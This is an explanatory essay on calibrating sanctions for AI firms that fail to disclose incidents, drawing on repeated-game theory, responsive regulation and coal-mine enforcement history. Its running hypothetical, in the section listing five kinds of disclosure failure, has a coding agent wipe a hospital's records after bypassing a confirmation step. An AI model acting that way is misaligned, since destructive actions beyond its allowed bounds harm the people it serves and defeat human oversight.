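# How regulators should calibrate sanctions when AI firms mishandle incident disclosure

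## Disclosure failures and the theory of escalating enforcement

AI incident disclosure means telling a regulator, affected parties or the public that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm, or has acted outside its permitted bounds. Airlines, hospitals and banks have long had similar reporting duties, but AI developers have acquired them only recently. The European Union's AI Act requires a report after a "serious incident", and California's SB 53 requires one after a "critical safety incident". Regulators must now decide, as they have in those other industries, how severely to sanction a firm that reports late, reports only part of what happened or stays silent.

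Calibrating sanctions is difficult because regulators learn of most AI incidents from the firms they could punish for them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) describes an information deficit between industry and government, and public sources fill little of it. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but it covers tangible harms from deployed systems and leaves out near misses and vulnerabilities. If a model misbehaves in a developer's test environment and an engineer stops it in time, there may be no witness outside the company. Every developer therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the next incident if the regulator punishes candid reports heavily or does little about concealed incidents.

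*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats reporting duties as a way to give regulators visibility into AI development. It considers pairing those duties with a supervisory authority that could identify and sanction non-compliance, or with a licence requirement for deploying, and perhaps developing, the most capable models. An authority with those powers could choose from a wide range of penalties, and the theory of escalating enforcement is about which to use and when.

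### Five kinds of disclosure failure

An incident and a disclosure failure are separate events. A developer can report a grave incident perfectly or lie about a trivial one. A regulator that sets a single penalty by the size of the damage fails to distinguish between the two events, and gives the firm with the worst incident the most to gain from hiding it. The US discount for self-reported violations rests on an exact version of this comparison between hiding and reporting.

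Suppose a coding agent wipes a hospital's appointment records, and the law gives the developer fifteen days to report the incident. The disclosure can fail in five ways.

| Failure | What the developer does | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Reports accurately, after the deadline | Files a full account on day 40 |
| Misclassified | Puts the event in a category that carries a lesser duty or none | Logs it as an ordinary software fault |
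| Partial | Reports true facts and omits material ones | Mentions the deletion but not that the agent bypassed a confirmation step |
| False | States something untrue | Writes that a hospital employee gave the command |
| Obstructive | Blocks questions about the event | Withholds or destroys the agent's logs after the regulator asks for them |

Never filing a report counts as late reporting that continues indefinitely, unless the firm wrongly concluded that it had no duty to report, in which case the failure is misclassification. One incident can also produce several failures.

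Disclosure failures differ in how much they reveal about the firm. A regulator can establish lateness by comparing two dates, but a slow internal investigation can cause it as easily as a decision to stall. Misclassification is often an honest mistake while the definitions are new; Kolt and colleagues noted that the scope and form of reporting remained open to interpretation even where the law required it. A partial report is harder to judge, since every sentence in it may be true and the regulator needs another source to notice the gap. Exposing a false statement also takes outside evidence, and an engineer can be sincerely wrong about a cause, though the firm will normally correct the record once it knows better. Obstruction begins only after the regulator has started asking questions, so the regulator mostly sees it first-hand. A regulator deciding how to respond will therefore often be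 unsure at first whether the firm has cheated.

### Tit-for-tat as a repeated game

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to model two parties who would both gain from cooperating but are both tempted to cheat. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) applies it to regulators and firms. The firm can comply or evade, and the agency can enforce the law flexibly or strictly.

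Scholz based his illustration on two air-pollution cases in California. In one district, the firm and the agency settled on a production change that each year cut emissions by roughly 100 tons and cost the firm perhaps $2 million. In another, a legal fight over a similar rule ended with a cut of 75 tons at best and a cost that probably exceeded $3 million. He then added two hypothetical outcomes. If the firm misleads a trusting agency, it pays only $1 million and cuts 50 tons. If the firm cooperates in good faith and the agency then insists on the full legal requirement as well, the firm pays $4 million and the agency gets 125 tons. Each side does best by exploiting the other's good faith, but both do worse in the legal fight than in the settlement.

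The same framework applies to disclosure. The firm can disclose an incident promptly and fully, or conceal it through any of the five failures. The regulator can respond flexibly, using the report to get the fault fixed, or punitively, using it to impose the largest penalty it can. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) assigns point values to the four outcomes, and the firm's are as follows.

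| | Regulator responds flexibly | Regulator responds punitively |
|---|---|---|
| Firm discloses | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Firm conceals | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The regulator's payoffs mirror the firm's. It scores 5 by punishing a firm that has told it everything and 0 by trusting a firm that hides. A regulator might want to punish candour because, as Scholz observed, agencies under pressure to show results after a well-publicised catastrophe are likely to crack down on all firms, whatever their record.

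If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm should conceal. Concealment earns it 5 rather than 3 against a flexible regulator and 1 rather than 0 against a punitive one. The regulator likewise does better by being punitive whatever the firm does, so each ends up with 1, when disclosure and flexibility would have earned each of them 3.

Repetition changes this, because each side can now respond to what the other did earlier. The simplest way to respond is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament of the repeated game, and tit-for-tat beat the other thirteen entries. He published the results and ran a second tournament with sixty-two entries, and tit-for-tat won again. He thought it succeeded because it never cheats first, retaliates at once,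 forgives at once, and is easy for an opponent to understand. He also said that it is not the ideal strategy in every environment, since the best strategy depends on who else is playing.

Whether tit-for-tat by the regulator makes honesty worthwhile for the firm depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Let w be the value of the next round relative to this one, calculated as the firm's discount factor for future money multiplied by the chance that there will be another round.

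A firm that always discloses earns 3 every round. If each round counts w times as much as the one before, this is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w). A firm that always conceals earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Disclosing does at least as well when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying through by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w ≥ 1/2. In general, the bound is w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from the first concealment (5), R is the payoff from disclosing (3), and P is the payoff in each round after the first concealment (1).

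A firm can cheat more cleverly by concealing one incident, disclosing the next while it is punished for the last, and then concealing again. Its payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − w²). Honesty is worth at least as much when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²), which simplifies to 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. The bound for this strategy is (T − R)/(R − S).

Axelrod proved that only these two plans need checking. Tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's last move, so if neither constant cheating nor cheating on every other move beats cooperation against it, no other plan does. The condition for lasting cooperation is therefore that w be at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with these payoffs. The totals below show how the ranking changes as w falls.

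| Weight on the future | Always disclose | Always conceal | Conceal every other incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

The middle row is the troublesome one. A firm with a weight of 0.6 has no reason to conceal everything, so a regulator would see a stream of good reports from it while receiving only half of the reports it should.

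The point values are arbitrary and a real developer's payoffs are hard to measure, so the formula is more useful than the figure of two thirds because it shows which penalties affect the threshold. If the regulator treats candid firms better, so that R rises from 3 to 4, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/4. If it gets better at finding hidden incidents, so that T falls from 5 to 4, the threshold drops to 1/3. A heavier penalty on firms that go on concealing lowers P but does not change the threshold, because a firm that conceals every other incident never receives P. Such a firm is affected by the penalty it still faces after it returns to honest reporting. If that penalty increases, so that S falls from 0 to −1, the threshold drops to 1/2. A regulator should therefore not cancel the penalty for the last concealment just because the latest report is a good one.

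Scholz got a similar result when he added fines to his model. In one of his examples, the threshold was 0.67 before any sanctions. He then supposed that an evasive firm facing a strict agency could expect $1,000 in sanctions, that a firm's own good conduct reduced this by $150, and that flexible enforcement reduced it by another $450. The threshold fell to 0.24, and only the two reductions affected that result. In this model, then, a large fine does not encourage disclosure if it falls on candid and secretive firms alike. Scholz also found that cooperation becomes less attractive if the agency gets better at extracting costly improvements from cooperative firms while evasive ones carry on as before. In his example, an extra $150 of cost raised the threshold from 0.67 to 0.92. A regulator would have the same effect if it responded to every honest report by demanding more from only the firm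 that made it.

Scholz took a cost of capital of 20 percent for an ordinary industrial company, which makes the weight w about 0.8 when a round lasts a year. That is above the two thirds that cooperation requires with Axelrod's payoffs. But a round lasts as long as the regulator needs to find out what the firm did. If that takes two years, the weight per round falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is too low to sustain cooperation. Slow detection therefore does damage even when the regulator eventually catches everyone. Financial distress also lowers the weight, since a firm close to bankruptcy cares little about later rounds. Axelrod also pointed out that if both sides know which round will be the last, neither has a motive to cooperate in that round, and by the same reasoning neither has a motive to cooperate in any earlier one.

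Scholz also asked whether a firm that has already cheated would want to return to cooperation. Such a firm knows it will be punished in the next round whatever it does. If it discloses, it earns 0 once and 3 in every round after that. If it keeps concealing, it earns 1 in every round. Returning is better when 3w/(1 − w) ≥ 1/(1 − w), or w ≥ 1/3, so any firm patient enough to have cooperated from the beginning is patient enough to return. But it will return only if the regulator lets it. Scholz contrasted tit-for-tat with a "trigger strategy", under which an agency permanently refuses cooperation to a firm with too many violations on its record. This deters petty cheating but gives a blacklisted firm no reason to improve.

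### What one misread move does

All this assumes that each side sees correctly what the other did. Suppose both play tit-for-tat, and in the third round the regulator mistakes an honest report for a partial one. In the fourth round it punishes the firm, which is still disclosing. In the fifth the firm responds by concealing, while the regulator, having just seen an honest report, is flexible again. In the sixth the regulator punishes that concealment, but the firm has already returned to disclosing. Punishment and concealment keep alternating, even though each side responds correctly to the other's last move.

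Axelrod described this as "an unending echo of alternating defections" and judged that tit-for-tat is in this respect not forgiving enough. Each side now alternates between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3. One official's mistake has led the firm to hide every second incident, so the points understate the harm to the public. A further misreading can lead the regulator to punish and the firm to conceal at the same time, which gives each side only 1 point a round.

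A more forgiving regulator can stop the echo. Suppose it ignores one in four apparent lapses, chosen at random. Each time the echo returns to the regulator, it has a one-in-four chance of ending, so on average it ends on the regulator's fourth turn. But forgiveness also weakens deterrence. Under the same payoffs, a firm that conceals once still gains 2 points, but its chance of losing 3 points in the next round falls to three quarters. Honesty now requires w × 3/4 × 3 ≥ 2, or w ≥ 0.89. If the regulator forgave more than a third of apparent lapses, even a perfectly patient firm (w = 1) would cheat.

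A lottery is a poor tool for a public authority, which can usually ask the firm for an explanation instead. A request for information, meaning a formal demand for documents or answers, gives the firm a chance to clear up a misreading before anyone retaliates, and it burdens the regulator much less than a mistaken penalty would. Pure tit-for-tat has only two moves, so a regulator that wants to make such requests needs a strategy with more.

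### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, supplied the missing steps. Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator's severity should depend on how the regulated firm behaves, starting with persuasion. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on the subject, calls their version arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement to emerge in recent years. At its centre is the enforcement pyramid, a ranked set of responses with the mildest at the wide base and the harshest at the narrow top. Their example has six layers:

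1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. civil monetary penalties
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary suspension of the licence to operate
6. permanent revocation of the licence

The width of each layer of the pyramid represents the share of enforcement activity that happens there, so most cases should begin and end with persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the pyramid's shape than its particular layers, which they expected to vary by industry.

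They argued for starting with persuasion partly because it is cheaper than litigation. They wrote that a mining inspectorate that punishes first will spend more time in court than in mines. They also argued from firms' motives for complying. Chester Bowles, who worked in the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This was one administrator's impression, not a survey finding. If it is even roughly right, a regulator that starts with punishment will mostly punish firms that would have done as it asked.

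Treating an honest mistake as cheating does some harm. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer called Smith who has misunderstood a rule and claimed too large a deduction. Smith would have apologised and paid, but an auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens him, so he fights back. A player in Scholz's model whose move is misread also retaliates, but out of calculation rather than injured pride. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that among companies this resentment spreads. Firms share methods of legal resistance and exploit loopholes, and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them. They also argue that regulators must rely more on persuasion in industries where technology moves too fast for detailed rules to keep up, a description that fits AI about as well as any industry.

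Their argument that applies most directly to disclosure is about information. John Braithwaite spent years watching inspectors in mines, nursing homes and other workplaces, and found that friendly persuaders got tips while inspectors who arrived looking like tough law enforcers learned little. A safety manager would take a friendly inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. The inspector could then use that evidence to be hard on head office. In an AI company, the person with such information might be an engineer who has read the agent's logs and knows what the report left out.

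The psychological evidence for escalating enforcement is thinner. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on a body of experiments, including more than fifty on rewards and other external inducements, in which conspicuous pressure tended to make people less willing to act later without it. They drew from this a "minimal sufficiency" principle, which is to use the least conspicuous pressure that secures compliance. Much of that research studied children and college students. The findings may also apply to a company's legal department, but the experiments do not establish this.

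Persuasion alone would fail, because a firm that cares only about money will exploit a regulator that never punishes. Ayres and Braithwaite were as critical of pure persuasion as of pure punishment. They argued that persuasion works at the base of the enforcement pyramid because the most severe sanction available, such as suspending a permit or withdrawing a model from the market, is at the top. They called an agency with great powers and a gentle manner a "benign big gun". When a firm knows that stalling will bring a warning, then a fine, and eventually the loss of its licence, it has some reason to take a regulator's polite request seriously.

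A severe sanction is a weak threat if the regulator has no lesser penalties beneath it. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. This is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, and the stations know it. The same thing happens when juries refuse to convict because they think the mandatory sentence is excessive. The regulator therefore needs a penalty that the public would accept for each grade of offence, with enough steps that it never has to choose between overreacting and doing nothing. Escalating penalties also discourage delay. Firms often gain by holding out while they negotiate, even when they mean to comply in the end, because every month of argument postpones the cost. If the penalty climbs while they hold out, they lose that gain. This argues for penalising a late incident report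 by the day rather than with a flat fine.

The evidence for the big gun is inconclusive. A study of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies found a cluster that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including a central bank that could take over other banks and drug regulators that could keep a product off the market. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that such powers are too blunt to use, and Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show which agencies achieved their goals. They also acknowledged how much depends on appearances. In a study by Keith Hawkins, British water-pollution inspectors got cooperation by hinting at terrible consequences, although the fines courts imposed were derisory and a litigious firm could have exposed the bluff by testing it.

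Later work has narrowed the claim. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research on civilian resistance to governments, in which nonviolent campaigns were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones and did worse when a violent wing accompanied them. The article concludes that the benign big gun fails as a general theory of how to control social action, because violence at the peak can backfire. Suspending a product is not violence, so the finding does not transfer directly to AI regulation, but it is a reason not to assume that a harsher peak always produces a more cooperative base. The approach also has a practical limit. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, accepted that it requires a big stick at the peak, and that big sticks are expensive and require a good deal of state capacity.

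The regulator should escalate only when the current step has failed, and only as far as it must to get compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted firms to have plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step, because they thought a regulator needs a reputation for fairness as well as ruthlessness. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, ties escalation to the absence of genuine effort by the firm. That test separates the five failures fairly well. A developer that misclassifies an incident, accepts the correction and refiles has made an effort, so the regulator has no reason to go beyond persuasion. Repeating the same misclassification three times after correction shows a lack of genuine effort. A false statement or a destroyed log is itself evidence against genuine effort and so a reason to start higher up, although the theory generally presumes that the regulator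 starts at the base.

The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the firm cooperates. In Scholz's version, this gives the firm a reason to cooperate. For Braithwaite, it also builds the firm's commitment to comply later. Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed the precept "Forgive but never forget" from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Many regulatory relationships come in episodes, such as an inspection and its follow-up visits, with a fresh start in between. A firm that has been through a serious episode can begin the next one at the base of the pyramid, and the regulator will still know how it behaved last time.

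Regulators can also de-escalate through the punishment itself. Ayres and Braithwaite describe penalties in which a short period of pain leads to a longer period of reintegration, and the firm shortens the pain by helping to administer the penalty. Their example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who then published reports on the companies' misconduct and on which senior managers should leave. This remedy suits disclosure failures unusually well because it produces the missing disclosure.

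Ayres and Braithwaite place a second pyramid, for a whole industry, above their pyramid of sanctions for a single firm. It runs from self-regulation, through rules that firms write and the state enforces, up to direct commands with automatic punishment. Anderljung and colleagues follow a similar order, from self-regulation as an important first step to a supervisory authority, with licensing as a stronger option. If many developers conceal incidents, a stricter regime for all of them may be appropriate, and the prospect of one gives the more careful developers a reason to press the others to disclose.

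The scheme gives regulators a lot of discretion, which they could use to go easy on friends or victimise the innocent. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted legal limits on the maximum sanction, appeal to independent courts, and participation by public-interest groups. Later researchers have tested the pyramid in competition and food law, and their results bear on how to design an AI penalty schedule.

### Trust and the conditions for it

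Scholz treated trust as simply long-term cooperation in the repeated game, which is narrower than the everyday meaning but can be observed. Between an AI developer and its regulator, trust means that the regulator acts on the firm's incident reports without checking each one, and that the firm reports without expecting the harshest available penalty as a result. It rests on a record of reports that later turned out to be accurate and complete. A firm has lost trust when the regulator begins to verify what it says, through audits, extra inspections or demands for raw logs, and has regained it when the regulator stops. Trust in this sense does not depend on sincerity. Ayres and Braithwaite asked whether responsibility "in the shadow of the axe" is real responsibility, and thought that people generally experience it as such, provided nobody keeps reminding them of the threat.

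Cooperation of this kind depends on three conditions, any of which can fail.

Escalating enforcement requires the firm and the regulator to expect to deal with each other again. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that persuasion fails with a firm that cares only about profit when the encounter is a one-off, such as a customs offence in a foreign country. A large developer that releases new models every year will meet the same regulator many times. A start-up that expects to run out of money or to sell itself might not, and the same is true of a large firm that believes one product launch will decide its future.

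The regulator must also be able to observe what the firm did soon enough to respond. This is harder for disclosure than for pollution or mine safety, because the conduct being regulated is the supply of information. An inspector can measure smoke without the factory's help, but a regulator that receives no report cannot tell whether the developer had no incident or hid one, so it cannot apply tit-for-tat. Enforcement then depends on the detection probability, the chance that the regulator learns of an unreported incident from another source, such as an employee, a victim, a journalist or another company's logs.

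Finally, the regulator must be able to use its top sanction. It needs the legal power, staff who can carry a case through, and enough political support to withstand the firm's reaction. A regulator with the legal power to withdraw a model from the market may find that sanction too drastic to use once hospitals, banks and ministries depend on the model, like an agency whose only sanction against a television station is to take it off the air.

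## Coal mines: prosecution, late notification and false records

John Braithwaite first developed his ideas about escalating enforcement for coal mines, and he and Ayres later applied them to regulation in general. He grew up in Ipswich, a Queensland coal town where 17 miners died in the Box Flat disaster of 1972, and expected to write an angry book about mine deaths. His book, *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), is a more detached study that compares mine safety in six countries and covers 39 coal-mine disasters, 19 of them in the United States since 1960.

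In a review of *To Punish or Persuade*, Elias (1984) reports that Braithwaite set aside accidents caused by unstoppable natural forces and found that violations of safety regulations were behind the deaths in 25 of the 39 disasters. Many of the disasters closely repeated earlier ones. When a coal-waste tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children, such slides were already common in the area. These cases suggest that many disasters had warnings that nobody acted on. They cannot show how much a given violation raises the risk, because Braithwaite studied only mines where disasters had happened and did not count those that broke the same rules without a disaster.

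He also studied the five US companies with the best safety records. Their managers gave priority to safety and drew clear lines of accountability. Their internal safety inspectors answered to people other than the mine's managers, so they could report a hazard without needing permission from a manager whom the report would embarrass.

Comparing countries gave Braithwaite limited evidence about sanctions. Annual deaths in US mining accidents fell from 3,241 in 1907 to 70 in 1983, and Britain had a similar decline. But Britain had punished mine operators less since it nationalised the industry, while the United States had punished them more. Braithwaite therefore looked for explanations other than sanctions, such as strong unions and the takeover of small mines by large companies with more uniform standards. He noted that 70 percent of US mining deaths in 1981 occurred in non-union mines, but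 that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of miners worked in them.

Braithwaite concluded that punishment and persuasion probably both work and that regulators should combine them. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, he later explained that business executives have "profit-maximising selves and law-abiding selves", and that different selves prevail at different moments. The book also called for a variety of sanctions against both companies and individuals, because a company that repeatedly pays the same fine can come to treat it as "a routine royalty on production", in the words of a summary by Prison Fellowship International.

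The 39 disasters are much better evidence that law-breaking kills miners than that sanctions should follow any particular order. No inspectorate in the study had tried persuasion at some mines and punishment at comparable ones. An inspectorate in New South Wales later came closer to such a test, unintentionally, when it went from hardly ever prosecuting to prosecuting after most deaths.

### New South Wales before and after Gretley

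Inspectors in New South Wales had long relied on persuasion, with almost no sanctions to back it up. *Crime Without Punishment* (Hopkins, 1989) examined a methane explosion that killed 14 workers at the state's Appin mine in 1979. Investigators found many safety violations and generally negligent management, but the state prosecuted no company officials. Hopkins thought that the inspectors had gradually adopted the companies' point of view, which made it much harder for them to enforce the law.

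The same inspectorate supervised an asbestos mine at Baryulgil, where many people died of asbestos-related disease. Its inspectors routinely warned managers before visits, and the managers used the time to clean up or disguise the worst breaches. The inspectorate was also lenient with coal mines. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) reports that 33 people died in the state's coal mines in the seven years before the Gretley disaster, without a single prosecution.

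At about 5.30 in the morning on 14 November 1996, four men on the night shift at the Gretley colliery were cutting a new roadway with a continuous mining machine. They broke into the flooded workings of an abandoned mine, and all four drowned. Staunton's *Report of a formal investigation*, the official inquiry, describes the water rushing in "with tremendous force" through a hole in the face.

The mine had relied on government plans that misrepresented the old workings, but the inquiry also blamed the company's own staff. According to the Mining and Energy Union, which represents the state's miners, the inquiry found that the surveyor and managers had not researched the old workings or properly investigated reports of water in the weeks before the disaster.

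The inquiry called for more frequent prosecutions. In August 2004, almost eight years after the accident, a judge convicted two companies, two former mine managers and the surveyor. She held that the faulty government plans did not excuse them from checking for themselves. The companies were fined A$1.46 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Miners ready to strike over workplace-safety dispute*. The three individuals were fined between A$30,000 and A$42,000. An appeal court overturned the surveyor's conviction because he had not been involved in managing either company, but upheld the others.

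By then the state had changed its approach. The department responsible for mines adopted an enforcement policy in 1999 and set up an Investigations Unit staffed mainly by former police officers. By August 2008 it had won 33 prosecutions, most of them after a death or serious injury. Some defendants had been reckless, but others had been negligent only by the civil standard, which mining companies considered far too low for a criminal conviction.

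### How trust collapsed

Gunningham and Sinclair studied how this change had affected relations between inspectors and companies. They or their team conducted 151 interviews at 13 mine sites belonging to three companies, split about equally between managers and workers. They also interviewed twelve people in corporate management, ten inspectors and eight union officials. Most interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were held in private, on condition of anonymity. For the earlier period, they relied on secondary sources and on evidence given to a parliamentary inquiry into Baryulgil, including confidential company documents.

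They defined trust partly as a willingness to be vulnerable and partly as each side keeping its word, negotiating honestly and treating the other fairly. A company that tells an inspector about an accident or a breach hands over evidence that could convict it, so it will be open only if it expects the inspector not to take advantage. Their interviewees described how that expectation had disappeared in one part of the relationship after another.

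Managers had come to believe that they could face prosecution after any serious accident, however careful they had been. One told the researchers that it was "almost automatic that somebody's guilty". Many academics and trade unionists thought this fear was exaggerated, but managers acted on it, most visibly by telling inspectors less. Before Gretley, mines had answered questions freely and handed over documents voluntarily. Afterwards, one inspector said, managers became guarded even when the Investigations Unit was not involved, and in 10 to 20 percent of cases they refused to talk without a lawyer present. Another inspector could still work out what had happened, but it took longer, and sometimes he never found the root cause.

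The inspectors became defensive too. Many stopped giving safety advice because they feared that a company would later use it as a defence in court. They preferred written notices to conversations, so there was less open discussion of what had gone wrong. A manager who spoke frankly now risked more and got less help. In the repeated game, this lowers the payoff from disclosing. With Axelrod's point values, a fall in that payoff from 3 to 2.5 raises the threshold for honest reporting from two thirds to 1, so no firm that prefers money now to money later would keep disclosing every incident.

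The damage went beyond the company under investigation. The mining company Xstrata told a 2005 government review that prosecutions delayed the lessons from fatal accidents by more than two years, because the parties stayed "tight-lipped" until the case was over. One manager worried that inspectors had begun to investigate incidents with no serious outcome, and that this might discourage people from reporting them. Near misses are the easiest incidents for a mine to keep to itself, and they are also useful for preventing worse ones. A study of mine accidents by a researcher named Madsen, described in BYU News, found that what a mine learned from a minor accident faded within a year on average. Madsen recommended that investigators focus more on establishing exactly what happened and less on punishment.

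The breakdown had other causes besides prosecution. Companies said that the department had promised to approve certain diesel equipment and then broken its promise. Some regional inspectors had quoted managers' private remarks in official letters, which would make any manager more guarded in later conversations. Inspectors accused senior executives of understaffing mines and covering up flaws, and said that they often found basic breaches at mines that had just passed a company audit. A regulator could therefore lose trust without prosecuting anyone, by misusing what a company had told it in confidence.

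The interviews are better evidence about trust than about safety. Managers have an obvious interest in arguing against the prosecution of managers, and the Australian Coal Association Research Program helped to fund the project. Most of the inspectors interviewed agreed with the managers about the loss of information, which strengthens the findings, although some of them also resented the former police officers who had taken over part of their work. Nobody counted how many incidents went unreported before or after the change, and Gunningham and Sinclair said they had no credible statistics on how mistrust had affected accident rates.

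### The case for prosecution

The old relationship between managers and inspectors was friendly but did not protect miners. Managers talked openly to inspectors, who then did very little with what they heard. An inspectorate that receives honest reports and never acts on them keeps the industry's trust at the expense of the people the reports are about. Gunningham and Sinclair did not want to return to this approach, which they described as close to regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

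Prosecution also gave the families and workmates of the dead a public finding of responsibility. The Mining and Energy Union called the prosecution policy a major step forward. When Xstrata, which had bought the Gretley mine after the accident, appealed against the judgment, miners threatened an extended strike. Unions have a practical reason to care about prosecution, since their members supply many of the safety reports and bear the consequences when a company ignores those reports.

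One argument for prosecuting individuals in particular is deterrence. A fine of a few hundred thousand dollars is small for a multinational company, but a criminal trial frightens and humiliates a manager even if the fine is modest. The tougher regime also helped inspectors who had run out of other options. One inspector described a mine whose management was reluctant to fix the cause of a series of similar incidents despite his patience, so he called in the Investigations Unit, which is the kind of escalation the enforcement pyramid is meant to provide.

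The reforms after Gretley also improved the state's own records. Before the disaster, the inspectorate had no computer database that could produce proper incident reports. A senior regulator told the researchers that having to enter information in the new database had itself changed behaviour and accountability. The effect of the prosecutions is therefore hard to separate from that of the better records, training and investigations that came with them.

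It is uncertain whether prosecution made the mines safer. According to an analysis in International Coal News, a trade publication, safety improvements in the state's coal mines did not correlate with the move to what it called "automatic" prosecution. This does not show that prosecution failed, because Gunningham and Sinclair thought any benefit might take time to appear, and there were too few deaths each year for a reliable comparison.

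### What kept trust alive

A minority of inspectors kept good relations with their mines throughout. They still offered advice, told managers in advance when they were looking at a serious breach, and became stricter only when a mine would not cooperate. One called himself "80 per cent advisor and 20 per cent policeman". Managers at these mines reported high levels of trust, and one said his inspector would "only pull out the big guns if you are recalcitrant".

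Most of the electrical and mechanical engineering inspectors had also kept the trust of the engineers they dealt with. They held open meetings, usually every quarter, with representatives of each mine in their district. Participants could raise problems without fear of prosecution, and nobody took minutes. Attendance was reportedly between 95 and 100 percent. An AI regulator could hold similar meetings for safety engineers. But unrecorded conversations between a regulator and an industry can also lead to regulatory capture, so the regulator would need another way to show the public what it did with the information.

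These inspectors had preserved trust, which is easier than rebuilding it. Senior executives seldom met the inspectorate, and the researchers found no comparable recovery of trust between them. In 2005 the state created a new offence for workplace deaths caused by recklessness or intent, with penalties of up to A$1.6 million for a company and five years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors could in principle use it to distinguish the worst cases, but the government did not stop them from bringing the older charges against people who had only been careless, so the companies' sense of injustice remained.

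Gunningham proposed that the decision to prosecute should depend on how much risk the conduct created, the company's previous record, and how culpable it was. A company that recklessly ignored a danger could be prosecuted even if nobody was hurt, while one that had a fatal accident despite taking reasonable care would not be. He and Sinclair argued that a handful of well-chosen prosecutions a year could be enough to deter companies, because deterrence depends on what managers believe about the risk of punishment. For disclosure failures, the same approach would mean prosecuting a company that knowingly hid a harmless incident, but not one that promptly reported a disaster it had taken reasonable care to prevent.

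*Board of Inquiry Mine Safety Enforcement Policy*, Macken's report on an inquiry that the state's minister set up in 2007, recommended strengthening the middle range of responses and giving prosecutors more options. This addressed a gap, because for decades the inspectorate had in practice relied on either informal advice or criminal prosecution, and it had moved from overusing advice to overusing prosecution.

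Even a well-designed policy needs political support. Gunningham and Sinclair use the legal scholar Christine Parker's idea of a "compliance trap" to explain why. If a regulator makes tough moral demands that businesses regard as illegitimate, they will lobby the government to weaken the regulator, but if it avoids the conflict, it will have no effect. In New South Wales, the companies had already begun a campaign to dilute the safety laws while the unions pressed for vigorous enforcement, and the inspectorate could not settle that dispute by itself.

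### Sago and the 15-minute deadline

American mine law has dealt with late reporting much more directly. At 6.26 a.m. on 2 January 2006, an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia trapped miners underground, and 12 of them died. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Law Judge ruling in Sago mine explosion overturned* (2014), nobody contacted the federal mine inspectorate, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), for 84 minutes, until 7.50. Nobody tried to reach a member of the mine rescue team at home until 8.04.

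MSHA cited the operator, Wolf Run Mining, for failing to notify it immediately. An administrative law judge then reduced the finding of negligence. He reasoned that the operator was entitled to a reasonable opportunity to investigate before calling the authorities, that its managers were trying to carry out a rescue and did not want officials to bar them from the mine, and that the public holiday made officials hard to reach. In *Sago Mine Rescue Effort*, a set of published answers, MSHA rejected the last point, saying that its after-hours telephone messages listed emergency numbers.

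On appeal to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the two commissioners in the majority, Jordan and Nakamura, restored the finding of high negligence. They held that the judge had set the start of the reporting period too late and had been wrong to treat a deliberate failure to report as a mitigating factor. They called the managers' wish to help their colleagues admirable, but wrote that acting on it was exactly the kind of conduct the emergency rules were meant to prevent. They also criticised the operator for leaving the call to an official at home who knew little about the explosion. The penalties on two citations were $1,500 and $13,000, and the Department of Labor announced the ruling eight years after the deaths.

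An AI developer could make the judge's first argument in good faith. Its engineers may want to understand an incident before they tell anyone, and a premature report may turn out to be wrong. Sago shows the risk of accepting this argument for a first notification. The outside body may be able to help while the incident is still going on, and the people inside may be too busy or frightened to judge how much time they have. A regulator can ask the developer to report immediately that an incident has happened and to explain it later.

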